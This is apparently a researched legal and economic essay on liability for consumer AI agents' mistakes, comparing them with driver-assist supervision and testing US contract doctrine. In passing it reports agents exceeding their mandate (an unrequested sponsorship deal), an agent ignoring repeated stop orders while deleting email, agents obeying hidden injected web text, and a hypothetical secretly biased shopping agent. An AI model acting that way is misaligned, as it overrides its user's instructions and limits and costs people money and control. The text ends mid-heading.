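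NHTSA treated the problem as a defect in the car, even though Tesla had told drivers to stay attentive. The drivers had passed Tesla's own engagement checks before they crashed, and investigators found those checks too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. Autopilot also switched off its steering when a driver tried to adjust the wheel, which discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving, and its name suggested that they were not in control. NHTSA described the resulting misuse as foreseeable.

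These figures do not show how often supervision fails, because the sample excludes drivers who corrected the car in time. Gaps in Tesla's data also prevented NHTSA from calculating a reliable crash rate. Studies that compare whole groups of cars are better evidence. One such IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models found that adding a Level 2 system to a car with crash-avoidance features did not lower its crash rate.

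### The recall, and what followed

In December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot in the United States. The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which features were on. By January 2026, 98.8% of the cars had received it, according to figures in NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

On the day NHTSA closed the first investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators later told Tesla they could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update.

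Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires an attentive driver despite its name, has since raised similar questions. In March 2026, NHTSA escalated an investigation covering 3.2 million cars. According to NHTSA (2026), in some of the crashes the system had failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired, or had alerted the driver too late to react. That September, a member of Congress cited 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further deaths in November, though a record that a system was on does not establish that it caused the crash.

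### Cameras that watch the driver

Many newer cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking, which tests attention more directly than checking whether they turn the wheel. Two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, show how such a check can fail. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, describes both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

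In San Antonio, a driver hit a stationary car at about 75 mph. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and otherwise looked at the car's central screen. Each glance at the road reset the timer for the next warning, so the software classed the driver as attentive. The driver had received two warnings in the previous half-minute but had still looked away for about half of that time or more.

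In the other crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using a phone, but the camera recorded the driver as looking ahead. When NTSB investigators had someone in a similar car hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the system recorded that person as looking at the road too.

Better ways to check drivers' attention exist. Euro NCAP, a European car-testing programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that can detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within half a minute, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Since July 2026, the EU has required all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers. But when IIHS rated 14 Level 2 systems in 2024, it found 11 poor, two marginal and one acceptable (IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024)). BlueCruise was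 rated poor overall, although its driver monitoring was acceptable and its attention reminders were good. A company can therefore do fairly well at checking for attention and still fail to detect an inattentive driver.

### A jury divides the blame

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

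McGee admitted to not paying attention. Tesla argued that McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami nevertheless found Tesla 33% responsible in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Tesla's share of the approximately $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

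Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation, but would not reduce them if it counted the full $129 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, argued that the law should not require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Chamber lists the appeal as pending, so the verdict may be overturned.

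As it stands, the verdict partly supports both sides of the argument about agents. The jury held the maker partly responsible despite the driver's duty to watch, but it put two-thirds of the blame on the driver. The money also went to bystanders, who had never agreed to supervise anything. A parent who loses $1,140 on the wrong flights is closer to McGee's position. If a court divided that loss the same way, the provider would owe $376 and the family would bear $764, assuming the parent could bring such a claim and no liability cap applied.

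### Britain's "user-in-charge"

The UK decided in advance who should answer for a self-driving car. Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, after a joint report by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform. The Act calls a person who is in a position to drive but is not driving the "user-in-charge". If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the user-in-charge does not commit the driving offence. A company with safety duties answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

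Because evidence suggests that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves, the Law Commissions concluded that a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe without anyone monitoring it. If the law accepts that nobody needs to monitor the car, it would be unfair to punish the person inside for failing to catch its mistakes. The Commissions also wanted regulators to respond to a mistake by making the company fix the system, which blaming the user would not achieve.

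The user-in-charge must still take over when the car issues a "transition demand", a clear request to do so, and loses the immunity if they have not done so within the time allowed. The user also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer generally compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

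This protection covers only cars that the government has authorised as self-driving, so it would not help someone using a Level 2 system. A carmaker could keep the driver responsible by never applying for authorisation. The 2024 Act makes that less attractive by restricting marketing that would lead people to think an unauthorised car can drive itself. In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force only in the second half of 2027, so few drivers have been able to test these rules.

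### How far do the lessons apply to agents?

A driver and a person using an agent differ in several ways that affect how well they can supervise:

| | Driver at Level 2 | User of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Has passed a driving test | Needs none |
| Attention | Watches one car | May run several tasks, or be asleep |
| What is at risk | Lives, including the driver's own | Usually money or data |
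| Time to respond | Often seconds | Seconds if the agent acts without asking, hours if it waits |
| Signs of a mistake | Usually visible through the windscreen | May require an old email, or be invisible |
| Limits set in advance | Speed and following distance | Spending, recipients, accounts and permissions |

The finding about attention applies most clearly to AI agents. Drivers are trained, have a single task and could die if they stop watching, but many stop anyway. A person with less training and less to lose is unlikely to watch an agent more faithfully because the terms of service require it. Laboratory research on vigilance supports this, and the driving studies show that the problem persists in daily life, despite repeated warnings and real danger. A provider could reply that agent users don't need to be as vigilant because mistakes do less harm. That is a fair reason to watch less,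 but it weakens the case for requiring users to monitor every task.

We can learn little about agents from takeover times. A car at 70 mph can't wait while its driver thinks, and stopping suddenly on a motorway is dangerous. An agent can usually pause before a purchase, which removes most of the time pressure. If it buys without asking, supervising it is more like supervising a car.

Limits set in advance look more promising in both cases because they work when nobody is paying attention. The NTSB concluded that if the Ford in Philadelphia had been going 45 mph, the speed limit, instead of 72 mph, its collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the harm. But Ford let drivers use BlueCruise without the feature that adjusts the car's speed to the limit. A spending cap that users have to find and switch on could also go unused, and it wouldn't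 catch errors such as a wrong date.

Problems are often harder for agent users to see than for drivers. NHTSA could ask whether an attentive driver would have seen the truck. But a user watching the screen closely would not see a hidden prompt injection, and the parent would not have seen there that the week was wrong. A rule that blames people for missing what an attentive person would have noticed is therefore harder to apply to agents than to cars.

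The British approach suggests a narrower duty, under which the user must respond to a clear request but need not monitor the agent between requests. The parent would then not be at fault if the agent bought the flights without asking. But a driver who receives a transition demand has to drive, which is a familiar task, while a user who receives an approval request has to judge whether the agent has made a mistake. People often get that judgment wrong even when they have to decide on every action.

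## Why make users responsible at all?

Users miss many of an agent's mistakes, but providers shouldn't necessarily pay for all of them. A user who is bad at catching a mistake may still be the person who could most easily have prevented it, for instance by not giving the agent a credit card. The case for user responsibility rests largely on choices that users make before the agent starts.

### Choices that belong to the user

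The user picks the task, connects the accounts and sets the limits. A provider can't know that one family can't afford to lose $1,140 or that another keeps a divorce lawyer's letters in the inbox. The user also knows, at least roughly, what they meant. If the parent had heard the new holiday dates at the school gate and typed the wrong ones, the provider would have had little chance of catching the error.

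In the example, though, the agent had found both of the school's messages and relied on the draft without asking. The argument from intent is weaker there, because the provider could have designed the agent to ask when two messages conflict.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which proposes certifying agents that act on online platforms, makes account holders responsible mainly for deliberate acts, such as giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. The provider is responsible when the agent exceeds the task's scope or ignores a withdrawn permission. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) gives users more responsibility. In its example, an agent misunderstands an instruction to phone someone, and the user, as the "approver", bears some of the consequences for not noticing in time. The framework assigns the largest share of responsibility to the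 agent itself, even though software can't compensate anyone.

### If providers paid for everything

If a provider refunded every loss in full, the parent would have no financial reason to spend fifteen seconds typing the dates. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) describes the general problem that victims who expect full compensation have no incentive to take care. But a refund wouldn't give the family its holiday back, so most parents would still take some care over flights. They might take less care over groceries, and might delegate more tasks than if they bore some of the risk.

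The opposite rule, excusing users whenever they had no control, is also flawed because it gives them a reason not to supervise their agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators of AI programs could avoid liability by failing to control them.

Careful users might also pay for careless users' mistakes. If half of a provider's customers lose $5 a year to mistakes and the other half lose $45, refunding everyone would add $25 to the average subscription. The careful half would pay $20 a year more than their own mistakes cost. A provider could reduce this subsidy by charging careless customers more, but it would have to watch how people use their agents.

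Providers might remove some features. Refunding one failed $5,000 transfer would take 250 months of revenue from a $20 monthly subscription, so a provider might block transfers. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) report that many manufacturers left their markets as product liability awards grew and insurance premiums became extremely high. But losing a feature isn't always bad for users. If transfers go wrong so often that customers wouldn't pay a price that covers the losses, the feature costs more than it is worth to them, regardless of who pays for those losses.

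### Answering for a human assistant

People are already responsible for what human agents do within the authority they've been given. Stern and Greenwood give the example of a bar manager who runs the menu and orders supplies for the bar. The bar has to pay, even if the owner would have chosen something else. They consider it well settled in American law that software can form contracts for its user too. Holding users to those contracts protects sellers such as airlines, which can't tell whether a customer's assistant misread a calendar.

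But an agent can go beyond what its user asked for. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he couldn't pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

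Yao argues that a general request for meetings shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. Employers are usually liable for harm their employees do at work, but people who hire an independent contractor and let the contractor choose the methods usually aren't liable for harm the contractor does. A user who sets a goal and lets the agent choose the steps is more like the contractor's customer. Yao would therefore place responsibility first on the companies that built or deployed the agent without spending caps or confirmation requests, but would hold users partly at fault if they had knowingly given it blanket authority to sign contracts or make payments. The parent is in a weaker position than Heyneman because the parent authorised the agent to buy flights for under $1,200.

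The comparison with human assistants also supports duties for the provider. An employer is responsible to outsiders for an assistant's work, but the assistant owes the employer loyalty and care. When terms make users responsible for an agent's work and the provider accepts no such duties, users take on an employer's responsibility without the protection that usually comes with it.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

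Guido Calabresi, an American judge and law professor, helped found the economic analysis of accident law. As he explains in *Neologisms Revisited* (2005), one of its aims is to reduce the total cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to place the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

If bargaining were free, users and providers could simply agree that whoever could prevent a loss most cheaply should do so, as Schäfer and Schönenberger explain. Nobody negotiates over a $20 subscription, so a court or legislature may have to choose. The test gives different answers for different mistakes:

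| What went wrong | Probable cheapest cost avoider |
|---|---|
| The user typed "May" but meant "June" | The user |
| The user gave the agent access to a savings account to order groceries | The user, if the agent offered narrower access |
| The agent charged the wrong card | The provider |
| The agent obeyed hidden text on a web page | The provider |
| The agent relied on the school's draft calendar although it had found the final notice | The provider |
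| The agent booked a 6 am flight, and the user had never mentioned departure times | Unclear |

These answers are judgments, and Calabresi stresses that which rule works best is an empirical question. When nobody knows who the cheapest cost avoider is, he suggests placing the loss on whoever can best find out. That would usually be the provider, which can learn from the records of millions of tasks, while each user sees only their own. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of tasks, about 82% of users will see no mistakes in their first twenty tasks.

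### When both sides can take care

The cheapest-cost-avoider test works best when either side could have prevented the loss alone. Often it is better for both to do something. Economists describe the aim as minimising this sum:

**x + y + p(x, y)L**

- **x** is the user's cost of care, including the value of their time.
- **y** is the provider's cost of care for the same task.
- **p(x, y)** is the chance of harm, which depends on how much care each side takes.
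- **L** is the size of the loss.

The first two terms are the cost of prevention, and the third is the expected loss that remains. Each side should take more care as long as spending another cent on it reduces the expected loss by more than a cent.

Suppose a user watches an agent for ten minutes while it makes a $200 purchase. If the user's time is worth $20 an hour, watching costs $3.33. If the chance of losing the $200 is 1%, the expected loss is $2, so watching isn't worthwhile even if it catches every mistake. An automatic check by the provider that costs 10 cents and prevents 80% of such losses would save $1.60 on average.

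Now suppose the agent is transferring $5,000, again with a 1% chance of losing it all. The user spends thirty seconds reviewing the transfer, which costs 17 cents, and catches half of the mistakes that would otherwise get through. The table shows the total cost per task, including the expected loss:

| Who takes care | $200 purchase, ten minutes of watching | $5,000 transfer, thirty-second review |
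|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $2.00 | $50.00 |
| User only | $3.33 | $25.17 |
| Provider only | **$0.50** | $10.10 |
| Both | $3.43 | **$5.27** |

The provider should check both the purchase and the transfer, but the user should review only the transfer. That review would be worthwhile even if it caught only one in fifty of the mistakes left after the provider's check. So the model supports asking users to do brief reviews when a lot of money is at stake, but not to watch the agent constantly.

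The provider also affects how effective the user's care is. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the best interface raised the share of bad requests that people refused from 45% to about 76%, and added about 9 cents' worth of time to each decision. If those rates held for the $5,000 transfer and the provider ran no other check, this interface would reduce the expected loss from $27.50 to about $12.

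### Which rule would make both sides careful?

If either users or providers bear every loss, liability gives the other side no incentive to take care. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger, a fixed split, such as half each, gives both sides too little incentive, because each saves only part of the loss it prevents.

Two other rules work better in the model. One makes the provider pay unless the user failed to take worthwhile care, and the other leaves the loss with the user unless the provider failed to take such care. Under either rule, both sides have a reason to take the right amount of care, provided courts set the standard correctly. A user who didn't watch the $200 purchase would have done nothing wrong, while one who approved the $5,000 transfer without looking might bear the loss.

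The rules require a court to know different things. To judge whether the provider took enough care, a court would need evidence about the agent's design, and the provider holds most of that evidence. Yao therefore suggests that missing or selectively kept logs should count against whoever controlled the logging.

Current liability caps weaken the provider's incentive to prevent losses. Suppose 1% of $5,000 transfers are lost entirely, and a more thorough check that costs $3 per transfer would prevent 80% of those losses. The check would save an average of $40 per transfer. But if a $240 cap limits what the provider owes, its expected liability is only $2.40 per transfer, and the check would reduce that by $1.92. A provider considering only its liability wouldn't run the check.

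Competition could also motivate providers to make their agents reliable, since customers may leave an unreliable one. Shavell notes that if customers knew a product's risks perfectly, they would pay less for riskier products, and firms would take the right precautions even without liability. But most people can't estimate a 1% error rate from their own experience, let alone compare it with a competitor's.

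The model assumes that people can take more care if they have a reason to, but research on vigilance and driving suggests that even strong motives don't keep people attentive for long. Shavell also shows that no liability rule can fully correct how often both sides engage in a risky activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. So under any rule, some users may delegate too much, or some providers may promote delegation too heavily.

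### Blame without control

If nothing the user does changes the chance of harm, as with a prompt injection the user can't see, making the user pay prevents mistakes only by discouraging people from using agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the person who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval component that caused the error is not. A party with no exposure is likely to invest too little in prevention.

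*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains how blame can fall on a person who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Another reading misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps. Early news reports blamed human error. Later accounts also pointed to the design of the control room and to managers who had ignored recurring problems with a clogged filter.

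Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots raised the nose until the plane stalled. At one point the angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back.

Elish points out that under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. An approval request could have the same effect for an AI agent, because once the user clicks "Approve", the provider can argue that only the user made a mistake.

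*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in current AI. If a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch it. *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) warns that even a right to an explanation could hurt users, because a court might presume they controlled an agent even if they couldn't understand the explanation.

Defenders of user responsibility can reply that Elish writes about public blame, mostly in the United States, and not about legal liability. Elish also acknowledges that blame doesn't always fall on the operator. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer. Defenders can also argue that consumers, unlike a nurse whose employer introduces a chatbot, choose to use an agent and benefit from it, so it seems fair for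 consumers to accept some of the risk. This is a good reason to hold them responsible for choosing to delegate a task, but a weaker reason to hold them responsible for missing a mistake they couldn't have seen, and the provider benefits from the agent too.

Public blame can also affect who pays in practice because, as Elish notes, people who believe an accident was their own fault may not use their legal rights. Summer Yue called the email deletion a "rookie mistake", although the agent had ignored repeated orders to stop. In the *Don't blame me* experiment, participants without a meaningful choice held the developer no more responsible for the drone's crash than other participants did.

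*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that it is hard to show a user was negligent under UK law because an agent's decisions aren't always foreseeable, but that this may become easier as the risks become better known. Holding users liable would be reasonable for known risks they can avoid, such as giving an agent unlimited spending power, but knowing that agents sometimes obey hidden text doesn't help a user see it.

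Some authors would therefore put more of the liability on companies. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) favours strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, so that firms can't avoid liability by pointing to an agent's autonomy. The paper places responsibility on the humans who configure the agent, who could include a consumer who sets permissions. Kim, in *Adhesive Terms and Liability for AI Agents*, proposes strict liability for harm to third parties, such as the person who lost a place on the gym's waiting list. These proposals don't settle whether courts would enforce the existing clauses against users.

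### Spreading the loss

Even if a user could have prevented a mistake, it may be better to share the cost among all subscribers. Losing $1,140 can leave a family struggling for the year. If one subscriber in 500 loses that much each year, covering those losses would cost each subscriber $2.28 a year, or 19 cents a month, before administrative costs.

Losses can be spread without making the provider liable. A separate insurance policy or a card's purchase protection could cover the family's flights. Shavell points out that insurance compensates people much more cheaply than lawsuits do, since estimates suggest that every dollar a victim receives through the liability system costs a dollar or more to administer. The main justification for liability therefore has to be that it prevents harm.

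Insurance can make people careless too, a problem economists call moral hazard, so insurers often cover only part of a loss. If the parent had to pay the first $100, for example, checking the dates would still be worthwhile, but a mistake would no longer be a disaster. Yao suggests giving providers a similar incentive by charging them lower premiums if their agents have safeguards such as confirmation requests and reliable logs. Otherwise, insurers might keep paying for the same mistake without anyone having a reason to fix it.

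### Should providers owe users loyalty?

Other proposals would have providers put their users' interests first, as doctors must for patients and trustees must for beneficiaries. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) argues for treating conversational AI systems as "digital fiduciaries", because people who rely on someone with more knowledge and different incentives are easy to exploit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes that developers of AI assistants owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

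Loyalty would matter most if the provider had a conflict of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a hypothetical platform that secretly instructs its shopping agent to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. A user who watched every click might see nothing wrong, because the agent would be buying the right product at the price shown. Only the provider could prevent that harm, by not giving the instruction.

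But a duty of loyalty wouldn't have saved the family's flights, because the agent wasn't favouring anyone when it relied on the draft calendar. A duty of care fits that mistake better, and it raises the familiar question of how much care is enough.

One objection is that fiduciary duties are too vague for software. *AI Agents and the Law* describes how a developer's rules about harmlessness can conflict with loyalty to the user, and suggests that an agent should be loyal except when this would break the law. That still leaves difficult cases, such as a lawful request that could hurt the user or someone else. Another objection is that the standard is so high that providers may prefer to call themselves independent contractors. Stern and Greenwood note this problem, but they also think that accepting some fiduciary duties could attract customers.

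Narrower promises, such as the defined duties that Loyal Agents recommends, would largely answer both objections. Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require an agent to get confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. A court could check for these features without deciding whether the software had been loyal.

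Such a standard might have required the agent to name the draft calendar as its source before it bought the tickets, though Yao concedes that users may get used to confirmation requests.

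## Would American courts and regulators uphold these clauses?

No American court has yet decided whether a company can enforce a clause that requires a consumer to supervise an AI agent. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). Kim expects companies' own terms of service to be the main form of regulation in the near term.

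A court would have to rely on older rules. It would consider whether the user agreed to the clause, then what the clause means, and then whether it is too unfair to enforce. California's rules matter most, because OpenAI and Anthropic choose California law in their terms. SpaceXSI chooses Texas law.

### Did the user agree?

Online terms can bind people who never read them. Under California law, a sign-up page with a link to the terms creates a contract if it gives reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user then clearly shows agreement through an action such as clicking a button. The Ninth Circuit (2026) applied this test to the alarm company SimpliSafe in August.

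Grok's sign-up page failed the test that same month. Austin Skaggs had sued xAI, as SpaceXSI was then called, for allegedly disclosing users' private queries, and the company tried to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. The notice about the terms was in small grey type at the bottom of a black page, below the line "Already have an account? Sign in." Goldman explains in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed* that the judge thought a new user would stop reading at that line, because it doesn't apply to new users. In October, a California judge refused to send a proposed class action over Grok subscriptions to arbitration, also because the plaintiff had not received clear enough notice, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Sued for $100 Million Over 9-Step Subscription Cancelation* (2026).

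These rulings concerned where the cases would be heard, but their reasoning applies to all the linked terms. A user who never agreed to those terms has not agreed to supervise Grok, accept a liability cap or indemnify the company.

Other cases have depended on equally small details. In July, a judge in the same federal district as the Skaggs case refused to enforce a laser clinic's terms because its button did not make clear that clicking it meant agreeing (National Law Review, *"GET MORE INFO" IS NOT AN AGREEMENT*, 2026). Two weeks later, another judge in the district upheld the property website Redfin's terms (Sandberg, *THE POWER OF CLICKING CONTINUE*, 2026). *Getting a Bad Wrap* (2025), a survey of California cases, found that courts generally deferred to sellers. Providers can also fix the problem easily. A lawyer quoted in PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid* points out that a compulsory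 checkbox would have avoided the dispute over Grok's page design. So this defence may help some current users, but it probably won't last.

Clauses that a provider adds after users sign up raise a separate problem. OpenAI wrote its section on dots this autumn, after many subscribers had opened accounts. It promises 30 days' notice, by email or in the product, of changes that materially harm users, while other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. SpaceXSI promises only to update the date at the top of the page, and treats continued use as acceptance. In August, the federal appeals court for several mid-Atlantic states refused to enforce a rent-payment website's arbitration agreement because the company could change it at will without telling anyone, according to Goldman. The court was applying Maryland law, so a Texas court might disagree. But a Grok user who never saw the wording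 on Agentic Actions could reasonably argue that changing a date on a web page did not create a new contract.

### Which reading would a court choose?

If the user did agree, the court has to interpret the clause. When other rules of interpretation don't settle its meaning, section 1654 of California's Civil Code requires courts to read uncertain language against whoever caused the uncertainty. In a standard-form contract, that is the company that wrote it.

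This rule could help users of dots. OpenAI requires "appropriate" oversight without defining the term, so a court could read it in the customer's favour, as oversight that an ordinary person can manage with the product's controls. A parent who read an approval request, saw nothing wrong and clicked "Approve" might then have done enough, even though the dates came from the wrong school notice.

OpenAI could rely instead on a separate sentence that makes users responsible for a dot's actions, whether or not they were careless. The parent could reply that this makes the oversight clause pointless as a rule about losses, because users would bear every loss even if their oversight was appropriate. OpenAI's best answer is that the oversight clause has another purpose, such as giving the company grounds to close a careless user's account.

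The rule could also strengthen a user's argument that an agent obeying a thief's hidden text was not acting "on your behalf". But the rule applies only where the wording is in doubt, and Anthropic makes users responsible for "all Actions", which leaves a court less room to find that the user's share of responsibility depends on fault.

### How courts decide that a term is unconscionable

A court can refuse to enforce even a clear term if it is unconscionable. The leading case is *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams had bought household goods in instalments from a store in Washington, D.C. The contract spread each payment across all her purchases, so she would own none of them until she had paid off the whole balance. When she defaulted after buying a $514.95 stereo, the store tried to take back everything she had bought since 1957. The appeals court defined unconscionability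 as "an absence of meaningful choice" for one side, together with terms "unreasonably favorable to the other party". It sent the case back for the trial court to examine how the parties had made the contract, without striking out the clause itself.

Section 2-302 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that most states have adopted for sales of goods, lets judges refuse to enforce a contract with an unconscionable clause, remove the clause, or limit it to avoid an unconscionable result. Section 1670.5 of California's Civil Code extends these powers to all contracts, including subscriptions. Under both laws, a judge considers whether the term was unconscionable when the parties made the contract, so a bad outcome later isn't enough. Both sides can present evidence about the term's commercial setting, purpose and effect, which would let a user introduce research on how well people supervise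 agents.

California courts require two kinds of unfairness before they will refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable. Procedural unconscionability concerns how the parties agreed, and comes from oppression (no real chance to negotiate) or surprise (a term hidden in the small print). Substantive unconscionability means that the term itself is too harsh or one-sided. In *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), the California Supreme Court explained that the two work on a sliding scale: the more unfair the term, the less unfair the process has to be, and vice versa. The Restatement of Consumer Contracts, an influential summary that the American Law Institute approved in 2022, takes the same approach. Its examples of substantively unfair terms include ones that unreasonably limit a business's liability for its negligence or expand the consumer's liability.

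A take-it-or-leave-it contract has some procedural unfairness by nature, so a user of an agent could probably meet that half of the test. But the unfairness is modest if the user could easily have done without the product, as most people can. The user would therefore need strong evidence that the clause itself is unfair.

### Is it unfair to require what few people can do?

The argument against a supervision clause has five premises:

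1. The clause makes users bear losses from the agent's mistakes.
2. Typical users can't prevent most of those losses by supervising.
3. The provider could prevent many of them more cheaply.
4. The provider knew this, or should have known it, when it offered the contract.
5. A term is unreasonably one-sided if it puts a loss on the side that can't prevent it and excuses the side that can.

The first premise is the easiest to establish, especially if a court reads the clause together with the "as is" clause and the liability cap.

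The premise that users can't prevent the losses is strong for hidden mistakes and weaker for ones that a short, well-written approval request would reveal. Users can't see an instruction in invisible text, and people in Yan's experiment approved 40.3% of the actions that went too far, even when they decided on each one. But the experiments did not measure how often consumers catch errors in real bookings by current agents. A provider would add that supervision includes setting limits, which most people can do.

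The third premise varies in the same way. It holds for hidden text and the conflicting school notices, but not for a user who types "May" instead of "June". Providers may fairly point out that nobody can prevent all prompt injection, but that doesn't make users any better at preventing it.

Providers themselves have supplied much of the evidence for the fourth premise. Anthropic reported that only 13.6% of its paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Meta's executives acknowledged that people may approve requests reflexively, and Google warns that Gemini may buy something without permission. But a court would consider what the provider could have known when the user agreed to the terms. The older research on vigilance and automation would help users who signed up before these statements.

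The fifth premise is the most disputed. A California appeals court supported something like it in *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), after a farming company lost much of a tomato crop because its new sorting equipment could not handle the harvest. The court refused to enforce the manufacturer's disclaimer of warranties and its exclusion of indirect losses. It reasoned that the risk belonged with the party "best able to prevent its occurrence", which would rarely be the buyer of a complicated machine. This reasoning resembles Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. The court applied it even though the customer was a business, which courts usually protect less than a consumer.

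The official comment on section 2-302 weighs against this premise. It says the section aims to prevent oppression and unfair surprise, not to disturb the "allocation of risks because of superior bargaining power". In many ordinary contracts, people accept the risk of losses they can't prevent. Someone who buys a used car "as is" can't stop the gearbox from failing, but knows the risk and pays less because of it. So the premise needs a further condition, that the user neither expected the loss nor got a lower price for accepting it. Advertising that promises "no learning curve" would help a user meet that condition.

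With this addition, the argument gives a judge a good reason to limit a supervision clause, though not to throw it out entirely. A court could enforce the clause against a parent who typed the wrong month but refuse to enforce it against a user whose agent obeyed invisible text. The trip booked from a draft calendar falls between these cases, and the result might depend on whether the agent had shown the parent where it got the dates.

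Winning this argument would remove one of the provider's defences, but to get the $1,140 back the parent would still need a legal claim and would have to overcome the "as is" clause and the cap. A negligence claim may fail, because California law generally doesn't allow one party to a contract to sue the other in negligence for purely financial losses, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022). The parent might instead have a claim under the theory, which Stern and Greenwood discuss, that a provider is the customer's legal agent.

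Unconscionability is more useful to a user defending against a claim. If Anthropic demanded that a user cover its costs over a defamatory email that Claude had sent, a ruling that the indemnity was unconscionable would end that demand.

### What would providers say?

Providers' strongest reply to a claim of oppression is probably that nobody has to use an agent. The workers in *Armendariz* had to accept the employer's terms to get a job, whereas the parent could have booked the flights on the airline's website. However, Loyal Agents found that the terms of all four leading products shifted risk to the user, so a customer who wants an agent can't easily find one with better terms.

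The companies could also argue that they disclose the risk. Anthropic warns in plain language that actions may not "operate as you intended", and someone who has read that can hardly claim complete surprise. But the warning doesn't give users more power to negotiate or make hidden text visible to them.

Courts often uphold liability caps, too. In *Lewis v. YouTube* (2015), a California appeals court held a user to a clause limiting YouTube's liability after the company deleted the user's channel and only partly restored it. That user had paid nothing, whereas many agent users pay a subscription and trust the software with their money. Still, the cap may be harder to defeat than the supervision clause, because a limit on damages is a familiar term and doesn't require the user to do anything.

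Price also matters. A provider might argue that it can't insure flights for $20 a month. That argument is weak if one subscriber in 500 loses $1,140 a year, because covering the losses would add only 19 cents to each subscriber's monthly price. If one in 20 lost that much, coverage would add $4.75, and customers might reasonably prefer the cheaper product without it. The provider has the data to show which figure is closer to the truth.

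### Can a company excuse its own carelessness?

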